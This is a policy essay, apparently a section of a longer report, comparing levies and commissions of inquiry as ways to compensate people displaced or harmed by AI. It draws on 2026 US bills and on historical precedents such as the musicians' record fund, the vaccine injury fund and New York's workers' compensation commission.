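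Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the text on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, to collect comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced a shorter bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's safety measures, such as audits and incident reports for the largest developers, and mentions no help for displaced workers. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

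Other Democrats want to spend money sooner. A bill that Senator Mazie Hirono and others introduced in the same week as Banks's would allow up to $90 million in grants for workers affected by AI, according to Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*. That is about a ninth of what TAA received in 2017.

The third proposal would revive TAA itself. Representative Linda Sánchez and 19 other Democrats introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 4 March 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Ways and Means. The bill would let a single worker file a petition and would strike the word "importantly" from the causal test, so any contribution from trade would be enough. It would also cover remote and agency workers, and require the government to remind people of their rights before their unemployment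 insurance runs out.

These changes respond to many of the programme's failures, but trade would still have to be part of the cause of the job loss. A worker could qualify if their employer moved a call centre to Manila, but not if it replaced the call centre with an American chatbot. If the chatbot came from a French company, a lawyer might argue that the employer was importing a competing service.

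None of these proposals has become law. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. The House draft gives the Department of Labor two years to publish its study. If the new Congress passed the draft in early 2027, the results would be due in early 2029, and Congress would still have to create the programme.

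## The case for levies

Trade Adjustment Assistance used taxpayers' money, and an investigator had to connect each workplace's losses to imports before anyone got help. A levy is a charge on a product or activity, with the proceeds reserved for a stated purpose. Lawmakers, or the two sides in a negotiation, decide once that a product tends to cause a certain kind of loss. Every sale then adds to a fund, and the fund can pay people without anyone having to prove which sale hurt whom.

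Levies suit losses from lawful competition. If the sellers of translation software pass a levy on in their prices, it is paid by the buyers, who got the whole gain. Unions and governments tried versions of this long before AI, and the schemes differed in what they charged, whom they paid and how much proof they required.

### A quarter of a cent a record

By the 1930s sound films had put thousands of American cinema musicians out of work, and bars and radio stations were playing records where they might have hired a band. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, pointed out that musicians were unusual among displaced workers because they made the product that replaced them. From 1 August 1942 his members refused to make records. Decca gave in after 13 months. RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. Before then, Petrillo had turned down a personal request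 from President Roosevelt to end the strike.

The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents for each record, depending on its price. The union used the money to hire musicians for free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. They didn't have to show that they had lost work because of records. But the union didn't try to find the people who had lost most, and those who had given up music for other jobs got nothing.

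Congress objected to the union's control of the money, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 barred employers from paying into funds that a union ran alone. Petrillo called a second strike, which lasted most of 1948. The strike ended with a new trust fund, run by an independent trustee, that also paid for free concerts. In the 1950s, musicians who worked regularly in the Los Angeles studios objected that payments on their own recordings were going to players elsewhere, and some of them formed a rival union. In the 1960s the federation agreed that part of the money should go to the people who had played on the records.

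### Buying out the rules on the docks

West Coast longshoremen had protected their jobs with work rules. One limited the weight of a sling load, and others made men unload and reload cargo that was already stacked on pallets. In October 1960 their union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to give up most of these rules and let employers bring in machines. The employers' association promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million it had already paid, for a total of $29 million.

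The two sides first planned to measure the hours that machines saved and share the value, but this proved too difficult, so they settled on a fixed sum. A man could retire at 65 with $7,920 if he had worked on the docks for 25 years. Fully registered longshoremen also got a promise of no layoffs and a guaranteed minimum income if machines reduced their work. They had to show only their registration, age and length of service.

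Of the four, the agreement gave each worker the most, but it gave nothing to the less secure "B men", who took whatever work the fully registered men left. It also came at a lucky time, because cargo volumes grew and the employers never had to pay the income guarantee. Shipping containers later removed far more work, and in 1971 the longshoremen began a strike that lasted 134 days.

### Blank tapes and private homes

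In the 1950s German courts held that taping music at home infringed copyright, but nobody could tell who was doing it. GEMA, the society that collects payments for composers, wanted shops to take the names of people who bought tape recorders. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice refused, because checking what people taped would intrude on their homes. The next year parliament let people copy for private use and made the manufacturers of recorders pay up to 5% of their sales revenue. It extended the charge to blank media in 1985.

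Many European countries copied the idea, and a 2001 EU directive requires "fair compensation" for copyright owners in countries that permit private copying. In *Padawan* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may presume that a private buyer of a blank disc will use it for copying, but may not presume this of businesses that buy discs for other purposes.

A levy is still justified only if the group as a whole is harmed. In 2014 the British government legalised private copying without a levy, reasoning that copyright owners would lose little or nothing. The High Court quashed the change in 2015 because the government's evidence did not support that conclusion. The government had to show that composers as a group had not lost out, although no individual composer had to prove a lost sale.

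A levy can quickly become obsolete, as one did in the United States. A 1992 law imposed a levy of 2% on the price of digital audio recorders and 3% on the price of blank digital media, with the money going to record companies, performers and songwriters. It exempted computers. In 1999 a federal appeal court held that the law did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because it took its music from a computer's hard drive. People went on copying music with equipment that was not subject to the levy.

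### Seventy-five cents a dose

The US vaccine fund is the only one of the four that examines individual injuries. In the early 1980s parents filed so many lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine that several manufacturers stopped making it. In response, Congress created the programme in 1986, and it has accepted claims since October 1988. The tax that funds it at first varied with the estimated risk, from 6 cents for one vaccine to $4.56 for the combination that included whooping cough. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25.

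A claim goes through these steps:

1. The injured person, or a parent, files a petition against the government in a special federal court. The manufacturer takes no part.
2. The court checks the injury against an official table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. One entry is anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a measles vaccination.
3. If the injury matches, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can still win by proving another cause.
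4. If the injury is not on the table, or began outside the time limit, the claimant must prove that the vaccine probably caused it.
5. A successful claimant receives medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering.

The fund has paid out more than $5 billion and also covers the lawyers' fees in reasonable claims that fail. The officials who write the table decide which injuries the presumption covers. In 1995 they narrowed the entries for the whooping cough vaccine after scientific reviews, and many later claimants had to prove cause. In 2017 they added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections, which soon became the most common claim. Approval rates for Trade Adjustment Assistance also depended on how strict officials chose to be, but changes to the vaccine table are public and rest on published research.

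| Fund | Charge | Recipients | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | Up to 5 cents a record | Musicians hired for free concerts, later also recording musicians | None of lost work |
| Longshoremen | $29 million from employers as a group | Registered longshoremen | Registration, age and service |
| Private copying | A share of the price of recorders and blank media, or a fixed sum | Composers, performers and record companies | None of individual copying; in the EU, harm to copyright owners in general |
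| Vaccines | 75 cents per disease per dose | Injured people and their families | A listed injury in the time allowed, or else cause |

The first three funds paid people without recording who had suffered what, so a levy can fund compensation for a harm without any record of it being made.

### Casar's tax on AI sales

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from charges on data centres' electricity to a tax on layoffs. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. A tax on their sales would raise money from them now.

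Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced one such bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, in the U.S. House on 6 August 2026. It would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Each would pay either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes (the small units of text used to meter AI use) or 3% of what customers pay it for AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies, whichever is larger. The first amount would be larger only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which might happen with a chatbot that most people use for free.

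The rates rise with unemployment. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the starting rates apply while the U-4 unemployment rate is 5% or less. U-4 counts people who have given up looking for work as well as the officially unemployed.

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, modelled on the New Deal's job schemes. The agency would make grants to local governments, schools, nonprofits and others to create jobs in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be at least 30 hours a week and come with health cover and 12 weeks' paid family and medical leave, and a human would have to do the main duties. Up to 20% of the fund could pay for training.

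A levy would raise little compared with workers' losses. If taxable sales were $50 billion a year, a 2% levy would raise $1 billion. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, so the levy would provide about $7,000 for each lost job. The bill's 3% rate on sales would raise $1.5 billion, or about $10,500 per lost job, which is still less than one year of the 25% pay cut in the wage insurance example. If the $1 billion funded jobs at $70,000 each, it would pay for about 14,000, or one for every ten lost. The count of lost jobs excludes people whom employers never hired.

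*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes a problem with taxing companies that replace workers with AI. Such a tax might apply to a call centre that switches to chatbots, but it would probably miss a law firm that hires fewer paralegals without dismissing any, and it would favour a new company that never employed people. A levy on sales of AI services avoids this problem because it treats all three alike.

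They also object that each company defines its own tokens, so the same request can produce different counts in different models. This is a serious problem for a fixed tax per token, but less of one for Casar's tax, which is based on the tokens' value. A company that cut its text into twice as many tokens at half the price would owe the same. Someone would still have to put a market value on tokens that a company gives away or uses itself.

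Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there may be no sale to tax. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) explains that a company deploying such a model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Taxing these companies under the bill would therefore mean deciding whether the model caused the savings, a question that a levy was supposed to avoid.

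The unemployment trigger has the opposite weakness, because it ignores cause. If a banking crisis pushed U-4 to 8%, AI companies would pay more because of a recession they had not caused. Casar might answer that a recession would increase the need for public jobs, whatever its cause. In *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026), Choi and Connell propose a closer link to AI's effects, with an independent body tying the rate of a national sales tax on AI use to AI-induced unemployment or to changes in real wages. If real wages rose, the rate could become negative, and the government would subsidise AI. The independent body would need a trustworthy estimate of AI's effect on employment, or would have to treat every fall in wages as caused by AI.

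### Kelly's fund and Sanders's shares

Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act in the Senate on 24 September. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three new taxes on the largest technology companies: one on digital advertising revenue, one on AI use, and one on AI companies' "excess profits". An AI Horizon Fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and pay it back over time. Kelly's office did not say how much the taxes would raise. At least for now, the excess profits tax would have to raise its money from companies other than the three unprofitable ones that Ramzanali names.

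The fund would support small businesses and pay for work that leads to careers needing human judgement or physical presence. It would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's old wage for 26 weeks. Claimants would presumably not have to show that AI was involved. Of all the proposals, this is the simplest way to reach displaced workers, though it does nothing for a graduate who has not yet had a job. The president of the Teamsters and a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics are among those who praise the bill in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

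Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, notes that the bill's tax on use applies to "computational processing" in units of 10 kilobytes of data. Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 words of plain text. The unit is odd because a legal memo of that length would count as one unit and a two-megabyte picture as about 200, although the memo may have replaced far more paid work.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wants the government to take shares instead of cash. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, released in June, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robots. Each would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half of it. A company with 100 million shares would hand over another 100 million, which would halve every existing owner's stake. Companies would also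 owe the government more shares whenever they issued new ones, including to staff.

Each year the fund could pay out 5% of its average market value, for direct payments to the public and for needs such as health care and housing. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at around $7 trillion. A 5% payout would then be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the cash would have to come from dividends. The shareholders who own the other half of the companies would receive the same dividends, so the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

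The bill rests on a claim to ownership rather than on harm. Its findings treat AI as a public resource because AI's value comes from books, songs, computer code and conversations that people produced over generations. Petrillo similarly argued that the musicians had made the thing that replaced them, but the bill's payment is much less targeted. A person who lost a career to software would get the same $1,000 as one who got rich from it. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares, a power that none of the older funds had. Sanders said that the commission's members could work to stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses.

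None of the three bills has come to a vote, and they will lapse in January along with the adjustment assistance bills. By late September neither Kelly nor Sanders had a co-sponsor, while PRIA lists three for Casar. But public shares have support outside the left. In June President Trump told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public".

### Charging for attention and news

Companies that capture attention mostly sell it to advertisers, so advertising revenue is the obvious thing to tax. In 2021 Maryland became the first American state to do so, at rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. The money goes to schools. Business groups have fought the tax in court ever since, and in 2025 a federal appeal court struck down the part that barred companies from passing it on as a separate item on customers' bills. Austria has charged 5% on digital advertising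 since 2020 and uses some of the proceeds to help its news media adapt to the internet.

These taxes raise money, but they probably do little to change the design of apps. Suppose an extra half hour of scrolling earns a company 10 cents from advertisers. After a 5% tax it keeps 9.5 cents, and since showing the videos costs it almost nothing, it still profits from the extra half hour. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have proposed a 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. The company would still keep 5 cents under that tax, but they hope such a high rate would push companies towards subscriptions, which cost the same however long a person spends in the app.

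Kelly would spend the revenue from his advertising tax on programmes for workers, so the people whose attention the advertisers bought would get nothing unless they also needed those programmes. It is hard to say what a fund aimed at those people would pay for. Payments to each user would be tiny, and if they rose with the hours spent in an app, they would reward heavier use.

Payments for news are better aimed at the harm. A 2021 Australian law let the government force Google and Facebook into arbitration with news publishers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week, then made deals after the government softened the law. In 2024 its owner, Meta, said it would not renew them. Canada passed a similar law in 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a publishers' organisation shares out largely according to how many journalists each outlet employs. Meta avoided paying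 by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

Canadian publishers don't have to prove how many readers they lost to Google, and paying them by the number of journalists they employ supports reporting more directly than a copyright settlement does. But a company can escape such a law by dropping news, which leaves readers with less reliable information. To prevent this, the Australian government announced in December 2024 that it would charge large platforms whether or not they carried news, and reduce the charge for those that paid publishers. An AI company could try the same escape by making its chatbot stop using news sites. Casar's bill avoids this problem because a company would owe the tax on all its AI services. Local newsrooms could compete for the grants.

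### A price can become permission

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Lateness gradually rose to about twice its earlier level at those centres, but not at the four without a fine. When the six dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, parents went on arriving as late as before. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had felt obliged to the teachers who waited, but after the fine came to treat the extra time as something they could buy.

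Critics of levies fear that an employer who pays a 3% levy on its chatbot will feel that it owes nothing more to the people it dismisses. "A Fine Is a Price" found that parents collected their children late more often after day-care centres began fining them, and that they continued to do so after the fine was removed. A levy could have a similar effect, but the analogy is loose. The study covered ten centres in one city, and a higher fine might have worked. The parents also paid for each late arrival, whereas the employer would pay the same on a chatbot that replaced nobody. Few employers seem to be holding back from automation out of guilt. Lawmakers should worry more that the lateness continued after the fine ended, because this suggests that repealing a levy may not restore whatever restraint it weakened.

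Three of the four older levies were designed to permit the activity they charged for. West Coast employers bought the right to use machines, and German manufacturers paid so that their customers could copy music lawfully. People with vaccine injuries must claim from the fund before they can sue, and in 2011 the U.S. Supreme Court held that they cannot sue a manufacturer over a vaccine's design. Companies seldom accept a levy without getting something in return. If AI companies ask for immunity from lawsuits, that would be a reasonable trade for lost jobs, where claims fail anyway, but a bad one for captured attention, where families are starting to win.

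### What a tax on automation costs

A charge on AI services also discourages people from using them. If the translation software carried a 3% levy, its price would rise from $40 to $41.20 and sales would fall from 2,000 to 1,980. The levy would raise $2,376, about 4% of what the translators lost. It would waste only $12, the benefit buyers would lose on the 20 translations they no longer order. The $30 charge in the earlier example raised $45,000 but would waste $7,500. That charge is 25 times as large as the levy, and it would raise about 19 times as much revenue and waste 625 times as much.

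Economists who have tried to find the best rate have arrived at a low one. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning used estimates of how industrial robots had affected Americans' wages at different levels of pay. They weighed the fairer distribution a tax would bring against the lost output, and found that the best tax was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. Casar's starting rates fall inside that range, though an AI service is not an industrial robot and may affect different workers. Costinot and Werning also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, whereas Casar's rate would rise as unemployment got worse.

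Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), concluded that a tax on robots is worthwhile only while people who trained for routine jobs are still working. Younger people can choose other careers, so the best rate is zero once the older workers retire. This supports a temporary levy, but the argument for ending it is weaker for AI if nobody can tell students which careers are safe.

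Casar argues that his tax would help cancel an existing tax advantage for machines. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxes labour at 25.5% to 33.5% and equipment and software at about 5%. Wamhoff and colleagues give an example of how this happens. A business can deduct the whole cost of a $500,000 machine from its taxable income in the first year, but if it pays an employee the same sum over ten years, it must spread the deductions over that period. A levy of 2% or 3% would close little of the gap. Changing the deduction rules would address the gap directly, and would also cover machines that use no AI.

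Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax is for. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wants to slow job losses and pay for new jobs. These aims conflict, because a tax high enough to stop companies using AI would collect little from them. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Gordon and Patel expect a specific AI tax to slow adoption without raising much, and prefer to raise taxes on income from capital in general. A levy of 2% or 3% would probably slow adoption less than they expect, but they seem right that it wouldn't raise much. It could pay for a modest programme, but a large rise in unemployment would need money from general taxes too.

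### Who controls the fund

Opponents also doubt that the money will reach the people it was raised for, and the tobacco settlement gives them some reason to. The risk remains even when a fund has a clear purpose. Sanders's bill cites the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests some of the state's oil income and pays every resident a yearly dividend. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, partly because of politics. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help with a budget deficit, the state's highest court upheld the cut, and legislators have decided the amount each year since.

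Money can also sit in a fund when it ought to be spent. By the mid-2020s the vaccine fund had more than $4 billion, yet its limit on compensation for pain and suffering was still $250,000, the amount Congress set in 1986. The limit would have to be about $750,000 today to have the same buying power. Nobody diverted the money, but only Congress can raise the limit.

Casar's bill gives the most protection against diversion, since all the tax goes into one trust fund with a list of permitted uses. Sanders's bill leaves the division between cash payments and public services to later Congresses. Neither can stop a future Congress from changing the law. The musicians' fund also had disputes over control, but the people paying in and the people hoping to be paid had both signed the contract. If one side broke it, the musicians could strike or the payers could refuse to pay. The people who would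 benefit from an AI levy have no such contract, so they would depend on voters to defend the levy.

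## The case for commissions of inquiry

A commission of inquiry is a temporary official body that gathers evidence on a problem and publishes findings and proposals. Its supporters would begin by counting losses, because voters are unlikely to defend a fund for a loss that nobody has counted. In their view, a legislature cannot hold anyone accountable for a harm until someone with public authority has described it and established how many people it affects.

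A commission can count people whom a court would turn away, and it can judge what caused harm across a whole industry. But it does not compensate anyone, so its value depends on what others do with its findings.

### The handloom weavers

In the early nineteenth century, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain (an estimated 400,000, according to History of Information) wove cloth on hand-operated looms, mostly at home. Their pay fell, first as more people entered the trade and then as factories installed power looms. A weaver in Bolton, in Lancashire, could earn more than 20 shillings a week around 1800 but only about 6 by the early 1830s.

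A House of Commons committee heard the weavers' evidence in 1834 and 1835 and backed a minimum wage, which the House rejected. On 4 July 1837, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record, an MP asked for a royal commission to report "whether any and what measures could be devised for their relief". Royal commissions had no general power to force people to testify, so this one sent assistants around the weaving districts to collect evidence on wages and living conditions.

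The lawyer and economist Nassau Senior completed the final report in 1841. The commissioners accepted that the weavers were in distress, but thought that too many people were competing for the work and that a law to raise wages would not cure this. They favoured freer trade in food and better schooling, and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

An older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, attributes the result to the influence of laissez-faire principles. It adds that the commission's evidence showed sanitation and ventilation in the factories were becoming better than in the cottages, so the inquiry also helped the case for the machines. The commissioners put the weavers' losses on the official record without obliging anyone to act on them.

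### Counting the dead in Pittsburgh

In 1907 Crystal Eastman went to Pittsburgh to study work accidents. She took all 526 work deaths that the local coroner had recorded over twelve months, and she and her assistants asked the families how the accident had happened, what the worker had earned and what the employer had paid them. In more than half of the cases involving married men, the family had received $100 or less. The preface to her book, which ExplorePAHistory reproduces, describes the study as the first systematic investigation of all the cases in a representative American district.

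To win in court, a family had to prove negligence, and even then the employer had three defences: that the worker had known of the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had been careless too.

New York's legislature set up a commission on the subject in 1909, under Senator J. Mayhew Wainwright. *New York State's 2007 workers' compensation reform* quotes its instructions to study the causes of accidents and the compensation laws of other places, and to recommend legislation "by bill or otherwise" the next year. The commission could take evidence from employers, but its power to propose a bill mattered more. The *Third National Conference on Industrial Accidents and Workmen's Compensation* (1910) lists 14 members, eight of them state legislators. The others included Eastman, the former miners' union president John Mitchell and the builder Otto Eidlitz.

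The commissioners found that injured workers received only about 36 cents of each dollar that employers spent on liability insurance. In 1910 the legislature passed their bill, which required employers in a list of dangerous trades to pay fixed compensation for accidents regardless of fault.

Earl Ives, an injured railway worker, was among the first to claim, and his employer challenged the law. On 24 March 1911 New York's highest court struck it down, reasoning that it took property without due process because it made employers pay when they had done nothing wrong. The judges acknowledged the commission's research but thought its supporters should take their argument to the people rather than the courts.

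The next day a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in New York City killed 146 workers. The state set up another commission. Its investigation of factories was the largest any state had yet undertaken, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *The New York Factory Investigating Commission*. In 1913 voters approved a constitutional amendment that allowed compensation without fault. The legislature passed a new law, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in 1917.

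### Automation in the 1960s

Unemployment in the United States stayed high after the Korean War, and many people blamed machines. In August 1964 Congress created a commission to assess the effects of technological change over the coming decade. The New York Review of Books wrote that its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its 14 members included the car workers' union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and, after one member died, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. They met for two days a month, heard witnesses and ordered studies from experts, but could only make recommendations.

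*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". If output per hour rises by 3% a year and the labour force grows by 2%, the economy has to produce about 5% more each year to keep the same share of people employed (slightly less if working hours fall). In the late 1950s demand had grown too slowly for this. According to the commission, technology partly determined which workers lost their jobs, but the number who stayed unemployed depended on demand.

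The commission still thought displaced workers needed more help. It proposed that government act as employer of last resort, giving useful public jobs to people who could not find other work. It also wanted a guaranteed minimum family income, possibly through a negative income tax, which pays cash to households that earn too little to owe tax. Estimates of the cost ranged from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year.

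The members disagreed about how worried to be. Reuther and four others regretted that the report lacked "the tone of urgency", while the engineer Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, an electronics executive, thought it gave too little credit to technology. They also disagreed about a suggestion that private citizens should form a permanent body to monitor social change. Sporn objected that such a body would be "the denial of the essence of a free society".

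By then the problem seemed to be going away. Unemployment fell from 5.6% at the end of 1960 to 4.1% at the end of 1965. The economist Bill Mitchell, in *Automation and full employment*, attributes the fall to government stimulus. Congress largely ignored the two main proposals. In 1968 President Johnson appointed another commission, which also recommended a negative income tax. Richard Nixon's weaker version passed the House in 1970 but failed in the Senate.

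### A report on the press without the press

The main precedent for an inquiry into the quality of public information was private. In December 1942 Henry Luce, the publisher of *Time*, suggested a study of press freedom to Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago. Luce gave $200,000 (nearly $4 million today). Hutchins found another $15,000, according to Nieman Reports' *A Free and Responsible Press* (1947).

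Hutchins chose scholars and public figures and left out working journalists, thinking the group would be more objective without them. *The Hutchins Commission Turns 50* records that the commission met 17 times and heard 58 witnesses, though it could compel none of them to testify. The commission closed its sessions to encourage frankness, which annoyed the reporters trying to cover them. In *The Hutchins Commission, The Press and the Responsibility Concept*, Blanchard (1977) considers the secrecy a major obstacle to the report's acceptance.

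The commissioners concluded in March 1947 that press freedom was in danger. One reason was that the press had become more important while a smaller proportion of people could express their opinions through it (Nieman Reports, *Freedom for What?*, 1947). They also thought that owners had not served the public's needs and would invite government control if they continued to act this way. They wanted newspapers to act as "common carriers of public discussion" and proposed an independent agency to assess the press's performance each year.

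According to American Heritage, the commissioners had dropped stronger ideas, including a federal regulator for newspapers, and expected gratitude. Publishers and editors rejected the findings almost at once, and Colonel Robert McCormick of the *Chicago Tribune* paid for a 642-page rebuttal. Blanchard argues that the press still absorbed part of the message, because few editors wanted to deny having any responsibility to the public. A voluntary council to judge complaints about national news finally opened in 1973 and closed in 1984, after the *New York Times* and others had refused to cooperate.

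### Why one inquiry changed the law

Only the New York inquiry led directly to a new right to payment. Deaths are easy to count, and Eastman's figures described particular families who had lost a wage. The press commission had no comparable figures, because nobody records bad reporting the way coroners record deaths. But the other two inquiries did have figures, so having them doesn't fully explain the New York result. A weaver's fall in pay was as measurable as a steelworker's death, and the government published unemployment figures every month.

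The bigger difference was that many of the employers who would have to pay wanted the law. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, trace this to employers' growing uncertainty about whether an injured worker would recover nothing or win a large award. Between 1900 and 1911, the number of states restricting employers' usual defences in accidents outside the railways rose from 7 to 23, and state supreme court cases over workplace accidents not involving trains rose from 154 to 490 a year.

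Under workers' compensation, employers paid more people but faced no large awards. Some also shifted the cost to their workers. Non-union coal miners' wages fell enough to offset the whole expected gain in benefits, while union members lost much less. Insurers gained too. Their premiums from workers' compensation policies rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, while their employers' liability premiums fell by an estimated $41.5 million.

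Employers could not have arranged this with their workers, because courts refused to enforce agreements in which a worker gave up the right to sue before an accident. Germany had compensated work accidents regardless of fault since the 1880s and Britain since 1897, so there was already a suitable law to copy. After the Ives ruling, most American states made their schemes optional so that courts would not strike them down too, but an employer who stayed out lost the three old defences.

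Fishback and Kantor conclude that social reformers had less influence on whether states adopted these laws than on details such as the level of benefits. This probably would not have surprised Eastman, who said in a May 1910 speech, *Work Accidents and Employers' Liability*, that the subject was just becoming popular and that she was "the lucky one who had first gathered facts about it". Four inquiries are too few to prove what makes one succeed, but this history suggests that an official count is not enough by itself.

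In the 1910s, employers accepted fixed compensation schemes for workplace injuries in exchange for protection from unpredictable lawsuits. This suggests that an inquiry into AI might work where companies face similar lawsuits. Companies that make social media apps and chatbots might accept a fixed scheme for children's injuries for the same reason. An employer who replaces staff lawfully faces no such lawsuits, and so has little reason to accept a scheme. A scheme for children would also leave out adults who have lost only time.

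### Two commissions on AI and work

The current inquiries concentrate on jobs, where this pressure is weakest. The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce began work on 11 June 2026. Its co-chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican former speaker of the House. Two think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Urban Institute, host the commission. Strictly speaking, it is not an official body.

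City Colleges of Chicago's *AEI Urban Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce* (2026) lists the commission's 20 members, who include the heads of the Business Roundtable, the Communications Workers of America and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The commission has therefore avoided Hutchins's mistake of excluding the people being studied, though none of its members is listed as holding a post at an AI developer.

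In March, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the *Economy of the Future Commission Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to create an official commission. A House version followed in April and went to committee, according to LegiScan's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026).

| | Raimondo-Ryan commission | Economy of the Future Commission (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
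| Members | 20 commissioners and two co-chairs | 10 voting members chosen by congressional leaders, and four deputy secretaries without votes |
| Task | Assess AI's effect on jobs, skills, benefits and earnings, and offer policy options | Agree on recommendations for laws on training, education, the safety net, taxation and AI adoption |
| Evidence | Listening sessions, worker panels and visits to employers, all voluntary | Hearings, sworn testimony, subpoenas and data from federal agencies |
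| Reports | Policy "playbooks" over the year and a final report in 2027 | Interim report after 7 months, final report after 13 |
| Money | Donations from foundations, companies and individuals | $5.25 million from the Treasury |
| Who must respond | Nobody | Four cabinet secretaries, within 60 days of the final report |

The most important difference is the power to subpoena. If an insurer declined to tell Raimondo and Ryan how many clerks its chatbot had replaced, they could not compel an answer. The official commission could subpoena the insurer's records, and refusing to comply could be a crime. The public would have less access to those records, because the bill exempts the commission's records from the Freedom of Information Act.

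Even so, the bill does not require a count of people who have already lost work. In its interim report, the commission would estimate how AI will change employment in each of roughly 1,000 officially classified industries 5 and 10 years after the Act passes, and state its confidence in those estimates. Estimates by industry would be useful for planning, but translators work for publishers, hospitals, courts and law firms, so their losses could be hidden in the totals for a dozen industries. Eastman's method, which started with the people affected, would be more likely to find them.

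The bill also reserves no seat for workers. Congressional leaders would appoint four members of Congress and six outside experts in AI, education, retraining or taxation. On the Wainwright commission, employers and a union leader could settle some differences before the bill reached the legislature. Neither current commission has a mandate to study poor information or captured attention.

### Does an inquiry postpone action?

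An inquiry can give a government a respectable reason to do nothing. In December 1837, while the weavers' commission was at work, MPs debated a motion for immediate laws to raise the weavers' wages. According to Hansard, the seconder noted that the commission had been issued some months earlier and hoped that a minister would have something to say. The commission's final report came more than three years later. In 1968, appointing a commission helped President Johnson put off welfare reform until after the election, as he wanted.

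Several inquiries have already examined AI and work. Congress requested one in its 2021 defence act, and the result, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), built on a 2017 study. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) runs a private task force with the chip maker NVIDIA. Warner and Rounds themselves co-chair it with an NVIDIA co-founder, and Raimondo is a member (SCSP, *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report*, 2026). Its final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, is dated December 2026. An official commission would probably hear from many of the same experts.

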